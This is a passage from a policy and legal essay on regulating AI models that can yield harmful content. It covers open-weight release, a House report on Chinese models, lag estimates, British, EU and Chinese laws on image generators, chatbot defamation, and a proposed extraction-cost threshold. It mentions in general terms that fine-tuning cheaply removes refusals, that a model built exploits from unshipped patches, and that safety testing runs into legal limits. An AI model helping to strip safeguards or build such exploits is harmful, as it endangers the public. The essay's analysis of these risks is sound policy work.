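A developer could therefore train a very large open model that is near or below the threshold, although the European Commission could designate it as having systemic risk anyway.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not count as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The guidelines also treat someone who modifies a model as its provider, generally only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used for the original training. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so the AI Act's duties for model providers wouldn't normally apply to the person who removes a model's safeguards. Most of the responsibility stays with the original developer, who can do little about copies already released.

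### The House report on Chinese models

American politicians have worried more about who makes open models than about open weights themselves. On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China published a report by their Republican chairs on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. It compares this trend to the spread of Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove.

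Companies choose these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best closed ones. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb uses Chinese models each day for about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Airbnb runs its customised models on servers in the United States. The chairs accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data going directly to China.

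Two of the report's arguments involve latent knowledge. The first is that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that a company can adapt and rename a model without telling customers where it came from. The second is that Zhipu's newest model is about as good at building attacks on software as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing, according to the report.

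*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairs' 12 recommendations. They want Congress to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want companies to keep an "AI bill of materials", a record of the models in their products. Finally, they call for an American open-weight programme.

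These measures could reduce American companies' dependence on China, but they would do little about misuse, because criminals can download a model without a federal contract and would ignore a requirement to file a bill of materials. The call for American open-weight models also conflicts with the report's criticism of Chinese ones, because people could remove the safeguards from an American model just as easily. A programme to release American models would need something like OpenAI's worst-case tests before each release.

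### How long withholding weights delays access

Keeping a model's weights secret delays public access to its abilities only until someone publishes a comparable model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach each major open model's score on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the first closed model at that level. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the count continues until a better open model replaces it. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

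Other estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones are longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, compared hacking ability, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. AISI's hacking tests in July put two open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of test questions and found a larger gap when the questions were private.

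| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

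Public and private tests give different results, which is a reason to be cautious about the shortest estimates. Developers can train a model for a public test or accidentally include its questions in the training data, so open models may be further behind than their public scores suggest. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. AISI's figures, however, may overstate the gap, because its testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

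A delay of a few months is most useful when people can use the time to prepare. Security teams with access to a closed model can use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers have an open model of the same quality. But users also have to receive the fixes in time. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A few months helps much less against biological threats, because vaccines and laboratory controls can take years.

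Withholding weights also doesn't stop competitors from learning from a closed model's outputs. The House report says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using fake accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, companies that keep their weights secret may still help shorten the lag.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that progress in open models had made the dispute about restricting Mythos irrelevant. That seems too strong if the restriction gave security teams several months to fix flaws. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, doubts that releasing the weights would have been dangerous. He had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, since GLM-5.3 had reached the same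 level without obvious disaster. By the end of October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely kept this view but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.

The House report cites a more worrying case in South Korea, where an attacker breached several large financial institutions within days, reportedly using a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The case shows that criminals use open models, but not that the attack would have failed without one. It is too early to say who is right, because GLM-5.3's weights have been public for only a few months.

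None of these estimates applies to Anna Keller's address. Other developers will probably match Heron's chemistry within months, but they have no reason to reproduce one private person's details. If the forum deleted the old post, Heron's weights might be one of the few places where the address remained, and withholding them could permanently keep it from the public.

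## Laws against models that can produce prohibited content

Laws on harmful pictures and statements have mostly applied once someone makes or shares them. In 2026 Britain and the EU also made it illegal to make or sell certain AI tools. China already required companies to check both a model's training data and its answers before offering it to the public.

Laws against tools are simple to apply to an app built to undress people in photographs. They are much harder to apply to a general image model, which may be able to make the same pictures even though nobody intended it to and most users never ask for them.

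### Laws on sharing and making pictures

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person online without consent. It covers "digital forgeries", which are AI-made or edited pictures that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. The maximum prison sentence is two years if the picture shows an adult and three if it shows a child. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove a picture within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty.

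Someone who makes such a picture and keeps it doesn't commit the publication offence. The Act also places no duty on the developer whose model made the picture, unless the developer runs a platform that the Act covers.

British law applies earlier, when someone creates a fake intimate image of an adult or asks someone else to create one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought this offence into force on 6 February 2026. SCL's *This week’s Techlaw round-up* (2026) explains that the offence applies where there is no consent and no reasonable belief in consent. Britain has since legislated for a 48-hour removal duty, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026).

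### Defamation by chatbots

Defamation law also applies to outputs. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the answer included a made-up accusation that Mark Walters, an American radio host, had embezzled money from a gun rights group. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position, who had seen the warnings about errors, would not have taken the answer as fact. It also found that Walters had not shown negligence or actual malice and had suffered no damage.

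In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a post on X by its chatbot Grok. The post said that the campaign group Campact lived on taxpayers' money, when it relies on donations. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. Two differences from Walters's case help explain the different results. Grok's post was public, whereas only one sceptical journalist read ChatGPT's answer. Walters also wanted damages, which required him to prove fault, while a German claimant can get an injunction without proving any.

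A law against models that can defame people would make little sense, because any model that can write about people can write something false about them. The accusation against Walters was probably not stored in the weights, just as Anna Keller's imaginary fraud conviction was not.

### Britain's two offences against image generators

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A thing can be a program, electronic information or a service, so the offence can cover a file of model weights as well as a website. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence did not come into force on 29 June 2026, when other provisions did.

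The words "for use for creating" point to a generator's purpose, though the section doesn't mention intention. People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they didn't know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Those who make or adapt one have no such defence, presumably because it's hard to make something for a particular use without knowing that use.

Baroness Kidron, who had proposed a broader offence, complained in Parliament that the government had limited its offence to files "deliberately and exclusively created" for abuse (Hansard, 2026). The enacted text contains neither adverb, so a court could probably convict someone who adapted a model for this use even if the model could still draw landscapes. But she was right that the offence hardly affects general-purpose models. Lord Clement-Jones also said that the bill did not address such models, which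 people could manipulate into producing the same pictures (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

Kidron proposed that online services should at least have to assess the risk that people would use them to make such material. The government replied that this would create legal uncertainty and duplicate the Online Safety Act, which it planned to extend to more chatbots. Kidron said officials had told her that the extension covered only chatbots, not generative models in general. The House of Lords rejected her proposal by 145 votes to 121 in March 2026.

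The other British offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers generators of fake intimate images. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a person commits it by making, adapting or supplying a thing for use as such a generator, if a reasonable person would think that was what they were doing. It is a defence to prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the thing without the depicted person's consent. The maximum sentence is three years.

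This offence could reach a general model more easily. It would cover an image editor with a mode advertised for undressing people, even if the developer called it a toy. It probably wouldn't cover an ordinary photo editor with sensible safeguards, because a reasonable person wouldn't say that the developer had made it for that use. On 15 October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* gave police guidance on the offence, but courts will have to decide which general models it covers.

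### The EU's ban

The EU added its ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, divides the ban into three parts. A company may not put an AI system on the market for the purpose of creating child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images of identifiable people. It also may not put a system on the market without reasonable safety measures to prevent the creation of such material. Deployers, meaning people and organisations that use AI systems for anything other than personal, non-professional activity, may not use a system to create it.

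The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, so regulators have had no time to build a body of cases. The AI Act's maximum fine for prohibited practices is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. A system not intended to produce prohibited material breaks the ban only if producing it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

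The recital doesn't set how often a picture must appear across repeated attempts to count as "reproducible". One answer in ten is plainly enough, while once in a million attempts probably isn't. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, notes that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices don't cover the new bans.

The recital gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, output filters and systems for detecting abuse. Most of these offer little protection once a developer publishes the weights. The recital partly allows for this by saying that providers should anticipate circumvention "without significant technical modification", and that the corrective measures required should take account of how the provider released the system. It doesn't say whether a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning counts as significant. It is also somewhat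 unclear whether the ban covers a file of weights on its own, since it applies to AI systems, not models.

### China's pass marks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since 1 November 2025, uses numerical criteria where European and British law rely on words like "reasonable". It is formally voluntary, but companies use it for the security assessment they need before registering a public generative AI service. Some of the 31 risks it lists are political, so the prohibited content includes speech that would be lawful in Europe or America.

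Companies have to check sources of training data before using them and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. They then test samples of the data and ask the finished model questions from a bank of at least 2,000.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
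| Answers to questions from the bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row is a good idea because without it, a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything. A company also knows in advance what it has to achieve, which it doesn't under the British Act or the EU's ban.

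But the pass marks allow up to 160 unacceptable items in a sample of 4,000, and up to 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Those rates might be tolerable for rude remarks but would be absurd for child sexual abuse images. Sampling is also a poor way to detect rare material. If the software checks a random tenth of the data, it has a 90% chance of missing any given document.

Passing the data checks doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either, as CommonCanvas's drawings of Mickey Mouse show. A model can also pass the question tests by refusing when it should, even if it could answer.

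### One image model under five legal tests

Suppose the company behind Heron also makes Plover, an image model trained on ordinary photographs. Designers use it for advertisements and book covers. Nobody at the company wanted it to make sexual pictures of real people, but it can when its safeguards are off, because it has learned to draw people in general.

A test based on design depends on what the product is suited to. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony wasn't liable for what customers copied with its video recorders, because the machines were capable of substantial lawful uses. Plover easily passes this test, as would almost any general model, no matter how carelessly its developer released it.

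A purpose test depends on why the company made or supplied the product. In *Grokster* (2005), the same court held a file-sharing company liable because it had promoted its software for copyright infringement, even though the software also had lawful uses. Plover's developer passes this test too, but someone who fine-tunes a copy of Plover to make child sexual abuse images fails it, and would commit the new British offence once it is in force.

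A developer's knowledge is harder to judge. Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a hacking tool while believing that it is likely to be used for a crime. Plover's developer might be unaware of any misuse at release but learn of it a week later, when users report the first pictures. Every maker of a popular camera also knows that some customers will misuse it, so a law that relies on knowledge needs to specify how likely the misuse must be. Otherwise it would cover sellers of many ordinary products.

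A foreseeability test has the same problem, but worse, because after the Grok scandal of January 2026 no developer of a capable image model can say that such misuse was unforeseeable. The test works in the EU's ban only because the ban also considers precautions. The next table applies each test on its own to three versions of Plover.

| Test | Plover with good safeguards | Plover with none | A copy modified and sold for making such pictures |
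|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful if it has little other use |
| Purpose | Lawful | Lawful, unless other evidence shows intent | Unlawful |
| Knowledge | Depends on how much misuse the company knows about | Probably unlawful once reports arrive | Unlawful |
| Foreseeable use | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Reasonable precautions | Lawful | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Only the precautions test distinguishes between the first two versions, whose weights could be identical, so it is the most useful test for a general model that a company runs on its own servers. The purpose test is better for specialised tools, because it does not matter whether someone selling an abuse generator added adequate filters. However, the precautions test is the least predictable, and a developer may need to try to produce prohibited pictures to find out whether its safeguards work.

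### When testing is a crime

A tester who gets Plover to produce a child sexual abuse image may have committed a serious offence by making and possessing it, whereas a successful attempt in most other safety tests only shows that the safeguards failed. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that British developers could be criminally liable for creating and possessing such material, even for safety testing. A government memorandum published by the UK Parliament says that developers therefore can't tell when safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

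A tester can avoid producing an image by checking only whether Plover refuses a request before generating anything, but that tests the safeguard and not Plover's ability to produce the image.

The British Act therefore lets a minister create defences for authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the original plan, under which technology companies and child safety charities would check models before release. The minister's power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but testers are protected only once the minister has made regulations creating the defence and has authorised them, possibly with conditions. Without authorisation, a developer accused of making a generator could argue in its defence that its test served to prevent crime, but it would have to prove this in court.

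The power covers testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to produce prohibited material and whether people could use it to do so. Authorised testers can therefore look for an ability in Plover that its developer never intended. Finding it wouldn't make the developer guilty of creating a generator of child abuse material, because that offence depends on what the developer made or adapted the model to do. The Act permits these tests but doesn't require them, so a developer that would rather not know can choose not to test. Kidron's proposed duty to assess the risk would have made that harder.

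Under Recital 13, the EU ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it misbehave) where national law provides a defence. A company could therefore have to show that its safeguards work in a country where its staff aren't sure they are allowed to test them. A clear exemption in every member state would be better, with strict limits on who may test and what happens to the images.

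### Overbreadth and late remedies

The main objection to laws against tools is that they can restrict a lot of lawful work. A model that can draw the human body is useful to artists, doctors and clothes shops. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show children in sexual situations, because the ban also covered lawful expression. A law against every model that can make illegal pictures would cover far more lawful expression, and might allow only models that can't draw people.

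None of the laws described here goes that far, but the British offence on intimate images is still severe. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Sixth Supplementary Memorandum* (2026) describes it as a strict liability offence, so prosecutors needn't prove a guilty state of mind, and acknowledges that defendants have to prove the "reasonable steps" defence. The departments consider this fair because prosecutors must still prove what the defendant did and convince the court that a reasonable person would see it as making or supplying a generator, and because defendants know best what precautions they took. This reasoning is more convincing for a large company with a safety team and test records than for a volunteer who publishes a small image model and can't monitor how people use it.

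The EU's ban is narrower. For intimate images, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people made without consent. Recital 12 also allows for medical images, clothes try-on apps and non-realistic art. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by civil liberties groups, accepts that the ban is meant to address real harms but objects that legislators rushed it through the wrong procedure. It also notes that companies can still export AI systems that the EU prohibits.

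Supporters of these laws reply that a rule on outputs applies only after someone has made the picture. A 48-hour removal duty is useful, but a classmate can save and forward the picture in seconds, and the victim may never find every copy. Prosecuting users one at a time is also slow when one website can serve thousands of them.

This reply is convincing for sexual images but much weaker for defamation, where a correction can repair some of the damage. It justifies banning specialised tools and requiring precautions from companies that offer general ones, but not punishing a developer merely because someone found a prohibited ability in its model. The developer may have had no lawful way to look for it first.

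## Setting a legal threshold by how hard knowledge is to extract

A legal threshold could depend on how hard it is to extract harmful knowledge from a model and who has the means to do it. Such a rule would fall between banning every model that contains something harmful, which would cover almost all capable models, and acting only after a harmful output, which can be too late.

Courts and regulators already apply tests based on how hard information is to obtain. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper expect American judges to find a copy in a model only if people can extract the work "with relatively little effort". The EDPB (2024) considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant. In American trade secret law, information loses protection if competitors can readily work it out by proper means.

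Firearms law has a more detailed version. In the United States, a kit of parts can count as a gun if someone can readily turn it into one that fires. Small Arms Review lists eight factors that the federal firearms agency, the ATF, proposed for deciding what "readily" means: time, ease, expertise, equipment, the availability of missing parts, expense, how much has to change, and whether the process would ruin the object. No single factor is decisive. The ATF issued its final rule, *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms*, in 2022. The Supreme Court rejected a general challenge to the rule in 2025, noting that someone who had never seen one such kit had built a gun from it in 21 minutes.

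### The parts of extraction cost

Most of the firearms factors have counterparts for models.

| Part | What it covers | How a tester can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Attempts needed for one success | Repeat the request, or calculate from the model's probabilities |
| Computing | Hardware for running, searching or fine-tuning the model | Count processor hours at rental prices |
| Data | What the person must already have | Compare results with and without it |
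| Skill | Experience and hours of work | Time people with different levels of experience |
| Access | Chat, token probabilities, fine-tuning or the weights | List what each kind of customer can do |

The cost of queries depends on how often they succeed:

average cost of one success = price of one attempt ÷ chance of success

At $3 an attempt and a success rate of one in 20, each success costs $60 on average. The price of an attempt should include checking the answer, which in chemistry can cost far more than the query.

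Haviv and colleagues want extraction tests for data to work more like a PDF reader, which can open a file without being given any of its contents in advance. An auditor could give testers a song's title and first line and withhold the rest. If the testers need more of the song to extract the rest, the extra text counts towards the measured difficulty of extraction.

Access to the model is the hardest factor to account for when estimating the effort of extraction. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it, and Lemley and Cooper cite research in which fine-tuning on some books led a model to output text from other books in its training data. A test that uses only the chat window would miss this, so such a service needs its own estimate.

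An auditor couldn't test everything. According to Lemley and Cooper, testing about 0.1% of the Books3 collection on Llama models took more than a year of processor time. At that rate, the whole collection would take over 1,000 years. The auditor could test a random sample, famous works and anything people had complained about. The company shouldn't know the sample in advance, or it could block just those items. The auditor could publish the cost, the date and the level of access but keep the successful method confidential.

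Security laboratories already make similar assessments under the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying products such as smart cards. They rate attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment they require. A language model is harder to assess because it can do many more things than a smart card.

### One model offered in three ways

This example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. Someone wants help from the imaginary model Heron with a problem in hazardous chemistry. The same help would cost $20,000 elsewhere, mostly for a trained chemist's time. Of every 1,000 people who would misuse it, ten can already afford that. Skilled work costs $80 an hour, and each attempt to get the answer from Heron costs $3, including a quick check of the answer.

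The company could offer the same weights as a filtered service, an unfiltered service, or a download. The download needs two rows because the first user does work that later users can avoid.

| How people get Heron | Preparation | Chance per attempt | Extraction cost | People in 1,000 who can meet it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered service | $12,000 | 1 in 1,000 | $15,000 | 20 | $5,000 |
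| Unfiltered service | $400 | 1 in 20 | $460 | 500 | $19,540 |
| Download, first user | $1,740 | 1 in 20 | $1,800 | 250 | $18,200 |
| Download, later users | $120 | 1 in 20 | $180 | 600 | $19,820 |

Using the filtered service costs $15,000 on average: $12,000 for 150 hours of skilled preparation and $3,000 for 1,000 attempts. The first person to download Heron pays more than a customer of the unfiltered service, because setting up a large model takes work. But that person can share a modified copy with instructions, and later users then pay only $180. A regulator who measured only the first user's cost would conclude that the download was safer than the unfiltered service, but that would stop being true after perhaps a week, once the modified copy was available.

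The total cost depends heavily on the cost of checking each answer. If every attempt required a $200 experiment, the unfiltered service would cost $4,400 instead of $460. Skill may also be harder to buy than assumed in the table, because a criminal can't openly recruit a chemist.

The saving is a version of marginal risk, but for serious harm, the number of people who gain an ability they didn't have matters more. Ten people could already get the help. The filtered service adds ten to that group, and the download eventually adds 590.

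### A lyric, an address and hazardous chemistry

Suppose a legislature sets a single threshold of $1,000 for all listed material and prohibits offering a model in any way that lets people extract it for less. The filtered chemistry service is lawful because extraction costs $15,000, while the unfiltered one, at $460, is not. The download is lawful at release, when extraction costs $1,800, but becomes unlawful once a modified copy brings the cost down to $180.

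The same threshold is far too strict for the lyric. If getting the lyric past Heron Chat's filter costs $40, the filtered service is unlawful, even though anyone can read the words free on a fan site. A $5 threshold would be enough for the lyric, because hardly anyone would pay more than that to get a song out of a chatbot, but it would be far too low for hazardous chemistry.

The threshold for Anna Keller's address has to be calculated differently. There may be no other source to compare with, and the average user has no interest in where she lives. The calculation should instead consider the person most determined to find her, who might spend $2,000 and several weeks, so a threshold of $5,000 might be reasonable. Wrong answers also do harm, because they could send a stalker to somebody else's door.

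A threshold set in dollars may not work for the most dangerous science. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars, and $15,000 wouldn't deter such a group. A limit on how many more people could do serious harm would make more sense, though estimating that number would be much harder than adding up a computing bill.

The consequences of falling below the threshold should also depend on the kind of knowledge. For a lyric, the company could pay damages or buy a licence. For an address, it should have to stop the disclosure. For hazardous chemistry, the main consequence should be a ban on publishing the weights.

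### When extraction gets cheaper

A better extraction method could push a model below the threshold years after its release. Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a fixed level of ability becomes cheaper to reproduce even as the best models become more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end laptop a couple of years later. She compares this to nuclear weapons needing less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

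The best reply is to judge developers on the evidence available at release and require a margin for foreseeable improvements. Suppose extraction costs fall tenfold each year and people will use a model for three years. The cost would have to be $1 million at release to stay above $1,000 throughout. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers could have a much smaller margin, because it can retest every few months and strengthen its safeguards.

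This would treat developers fairly, but it wouldn't protect the public if extraction became easier sooner than expected. People could then easily extract the knowledge even if the developer had done nothing wrong.

### Proof, hiding and mere potential

A failed test can't prove that knowledge is absent, but a threshold rule requires only evidence that extraction costs at least a certain amount. If n independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success is below about 3/n. The average cost of success by that method is then at least

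price of one attempt × n ÷ 3

So the tester must spend about three times the threshold. For one item and one method, a $1,000 threshold requires 1,000 failed attempts at $3 each, and a $1 million threshold requires $3 million. Testers can often avoid this expense for known texts by calculating the probability directly, and for abilities they can use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate. Someone may still find a cheaper method, so the certificate should list the methods that failed.

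Developers might also hide knowledge because that is cheaper than removing it. Hiding may be enough for a song lyric on a well-run service. To reward removal where it matters, the law could require two figures for how hard the knowledge is to extract, one for customers and one for someone who holds the weights. A filter raises only the first figure, so the second would determine whether the company could publish the weights and how carefully it had to guard them. Unlearning would count only to the extent that it still raised the second figure after a relearning test.

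The objection that a rule on potential could reach any capable model is harder to answer. If the effort of extraction includes what the user supplies, the rule excludes tools such as Microsoft Word, which, as Lemley and Cooper point out, can produce all the *Harry Potter* books only if someone types them in. But the rule could still cover a model that is simply good at chemistry, which makes both harmless and hazardous work easier.

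After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime. A threshold rule for science could be limited in a similar way. It should cover a short list of grave harms, and falling below the threshold should lead to extra precautions. Only developers who skipped the tests or ignored the results should be punished.

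### Making the line predictable

Under the ATF's eight factors, a court can consider almost anything relevant, but a manufacturer can't tell from them in advance whether a kit meets the threshold. An AI developer would have the same problem, because two expert witnesses could in good faith estimate extraction costs of $300 and $30,000 for the same song by assuming different attackers.

A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a standard test with a fixed budget, price list and level of access. The test would also have to specify the sampler, since a systematic search can find passages that random draws rarely produce. A company that passed would be presumed to comply, though a claimant could rebut that presumption by extracting the knowledge more cheaply. Changes to the test would apply to new releases and to services the company still runs.

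The exact numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. That is acceptable if companies know them beforehand and still have to take basic precautions with a model just above the line.

### Comparison with rules on outputs and weights

The three approaches differ in what someone has to prove and in what they encourage developers to do.

| | Outputs only | Weights as such | Extraction cost |
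|---|---|---|---|
| What needs proof | The model produced the material | The weights contain it | Someone can get it out for less than the threshold |
| Who usually has the burden | The victim or prosecutor | The claimant, unless the law presumes the model contains it | The claimant for minor harms, the developer for grave ones |
| What it rewards | Reliable filters, but also harm that nobody notices | Careful training and removal | Anything that makes extraction harder |
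| Main weakness | It can come too late | It can cover knowledge nobody can reach | Estimates are uncertain and go out of date |

An output rule is the simplest to apply once somebody has the output, but Keller may never learn what a chatbot told a stranger about her. A rule on weights wouldn't require her to find an output, but she would have to prove what is inside a file she can't open. The company has the training data and can run thousands of tests at little expense, so it should bear most of the burden in her case. She would identify the information, and the company would test for it and document the result, as the EDPB already expects when a company claims that its model is anonymous.

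The owner of a song lyric can reasonably be asked to show first that the lyric is too easy to extract, by extracting it with less effort than the threshold and disclosing the prompts. The developer could then try to show that the prompts supplied the words or that the result was a fluke. For hazardous chemistry, the developer should have to show before release that extraction is hard enough, since no victim should have to prove afterwards that it was too easy.

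Lemley and Cooper would prefer copyright law to focus on outputs. In an ideal world, they write, Congress might delete "reproduced" from the definition of a copy, so that the law covered only copies that reach people. Without a new statute, judges might treat a copy that nobody can practically extract from a model as *de minimis*, or too trivial to infringe. That would extend existing cases, which have excused a work that appears briefly in the background of a film.

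For copyright, they are probably right. The loss from one copied lyric is small, a court can order payment later, and an output rule avoids arguments about samplers. They also object that calling weights a copy exposes developers to more damages merely for releasing their weights openly. A threshold rule would also be stricter with open weights, but for the better reason that extraction is easier and nobody can recall the model. That reason is strong for Keller's address and hazardous chemistry, and an output rule suits both poorly.

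A threshold rule gives developers a reason to keep outside researchers away, because developers may face new duties each time a researcher finds an easier way to extract knowledge. The other two rules largely avoid this problem. A threshold law would need to protect people who test models responsibly and report what they find.

### Making society harder to harm

All three rules focus on the model. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broader set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected part of managing AI risks.

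Kapoor and Narayanan argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restricting access to models relies on a single barrier, which may hold for only a few months before someone publishes an equally capable model. Keeping it in place would require governments to control more and more research and publishing. Resilience spreads the defences out, as in cybersecurity, where software companies answered earlier waves of attacks with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who report flaws. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

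In biology, laboratories that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and governments can track dangerous materials. These measures work whether an attacker learned the science from a model, a textbook or a former colleague.

In the chemistry example, controls on materials and equipment can matter more than the extraction cost. Suppose an attack needs $20,000 of expertise and $100,000 of materials and equipment. The unfiltered service cuts the total from $120,000 to $100,460, a saving of about 16%. If tighter controls then double the cost of materials and equipment, the total rises to $200,460, well above the $120,000 the attack cost before Heron existed.

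But the essay may be too optimistic about how quickly society can build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and that the American government is bad at the sustained, coordinated work resilience requires. Resilience also shifts much of the cost from AI companies to hospitals and taxpayers. RAND argues that resilience becomes more important as AI risks become more severe and spread more easily between systems, which is also when a slow start would do the most damage.

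It does very little for Keller, because once a stalker has her address, no public programme can make it harmless except by helping her move. Preventing individual harms like this still requires a rule that applies to the model or the service.

For hazardous abilities, the two approaches can work together. Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available, which governments can use to prepare. She supports modest delays in releasing such models but opposes trying to restrict them indefinitely, and she warns that even a well-used buffer might be too short if AI advances very fast. The benefit of a threshold that keeps weights private for six months depends mostly on the defences people build in that time.
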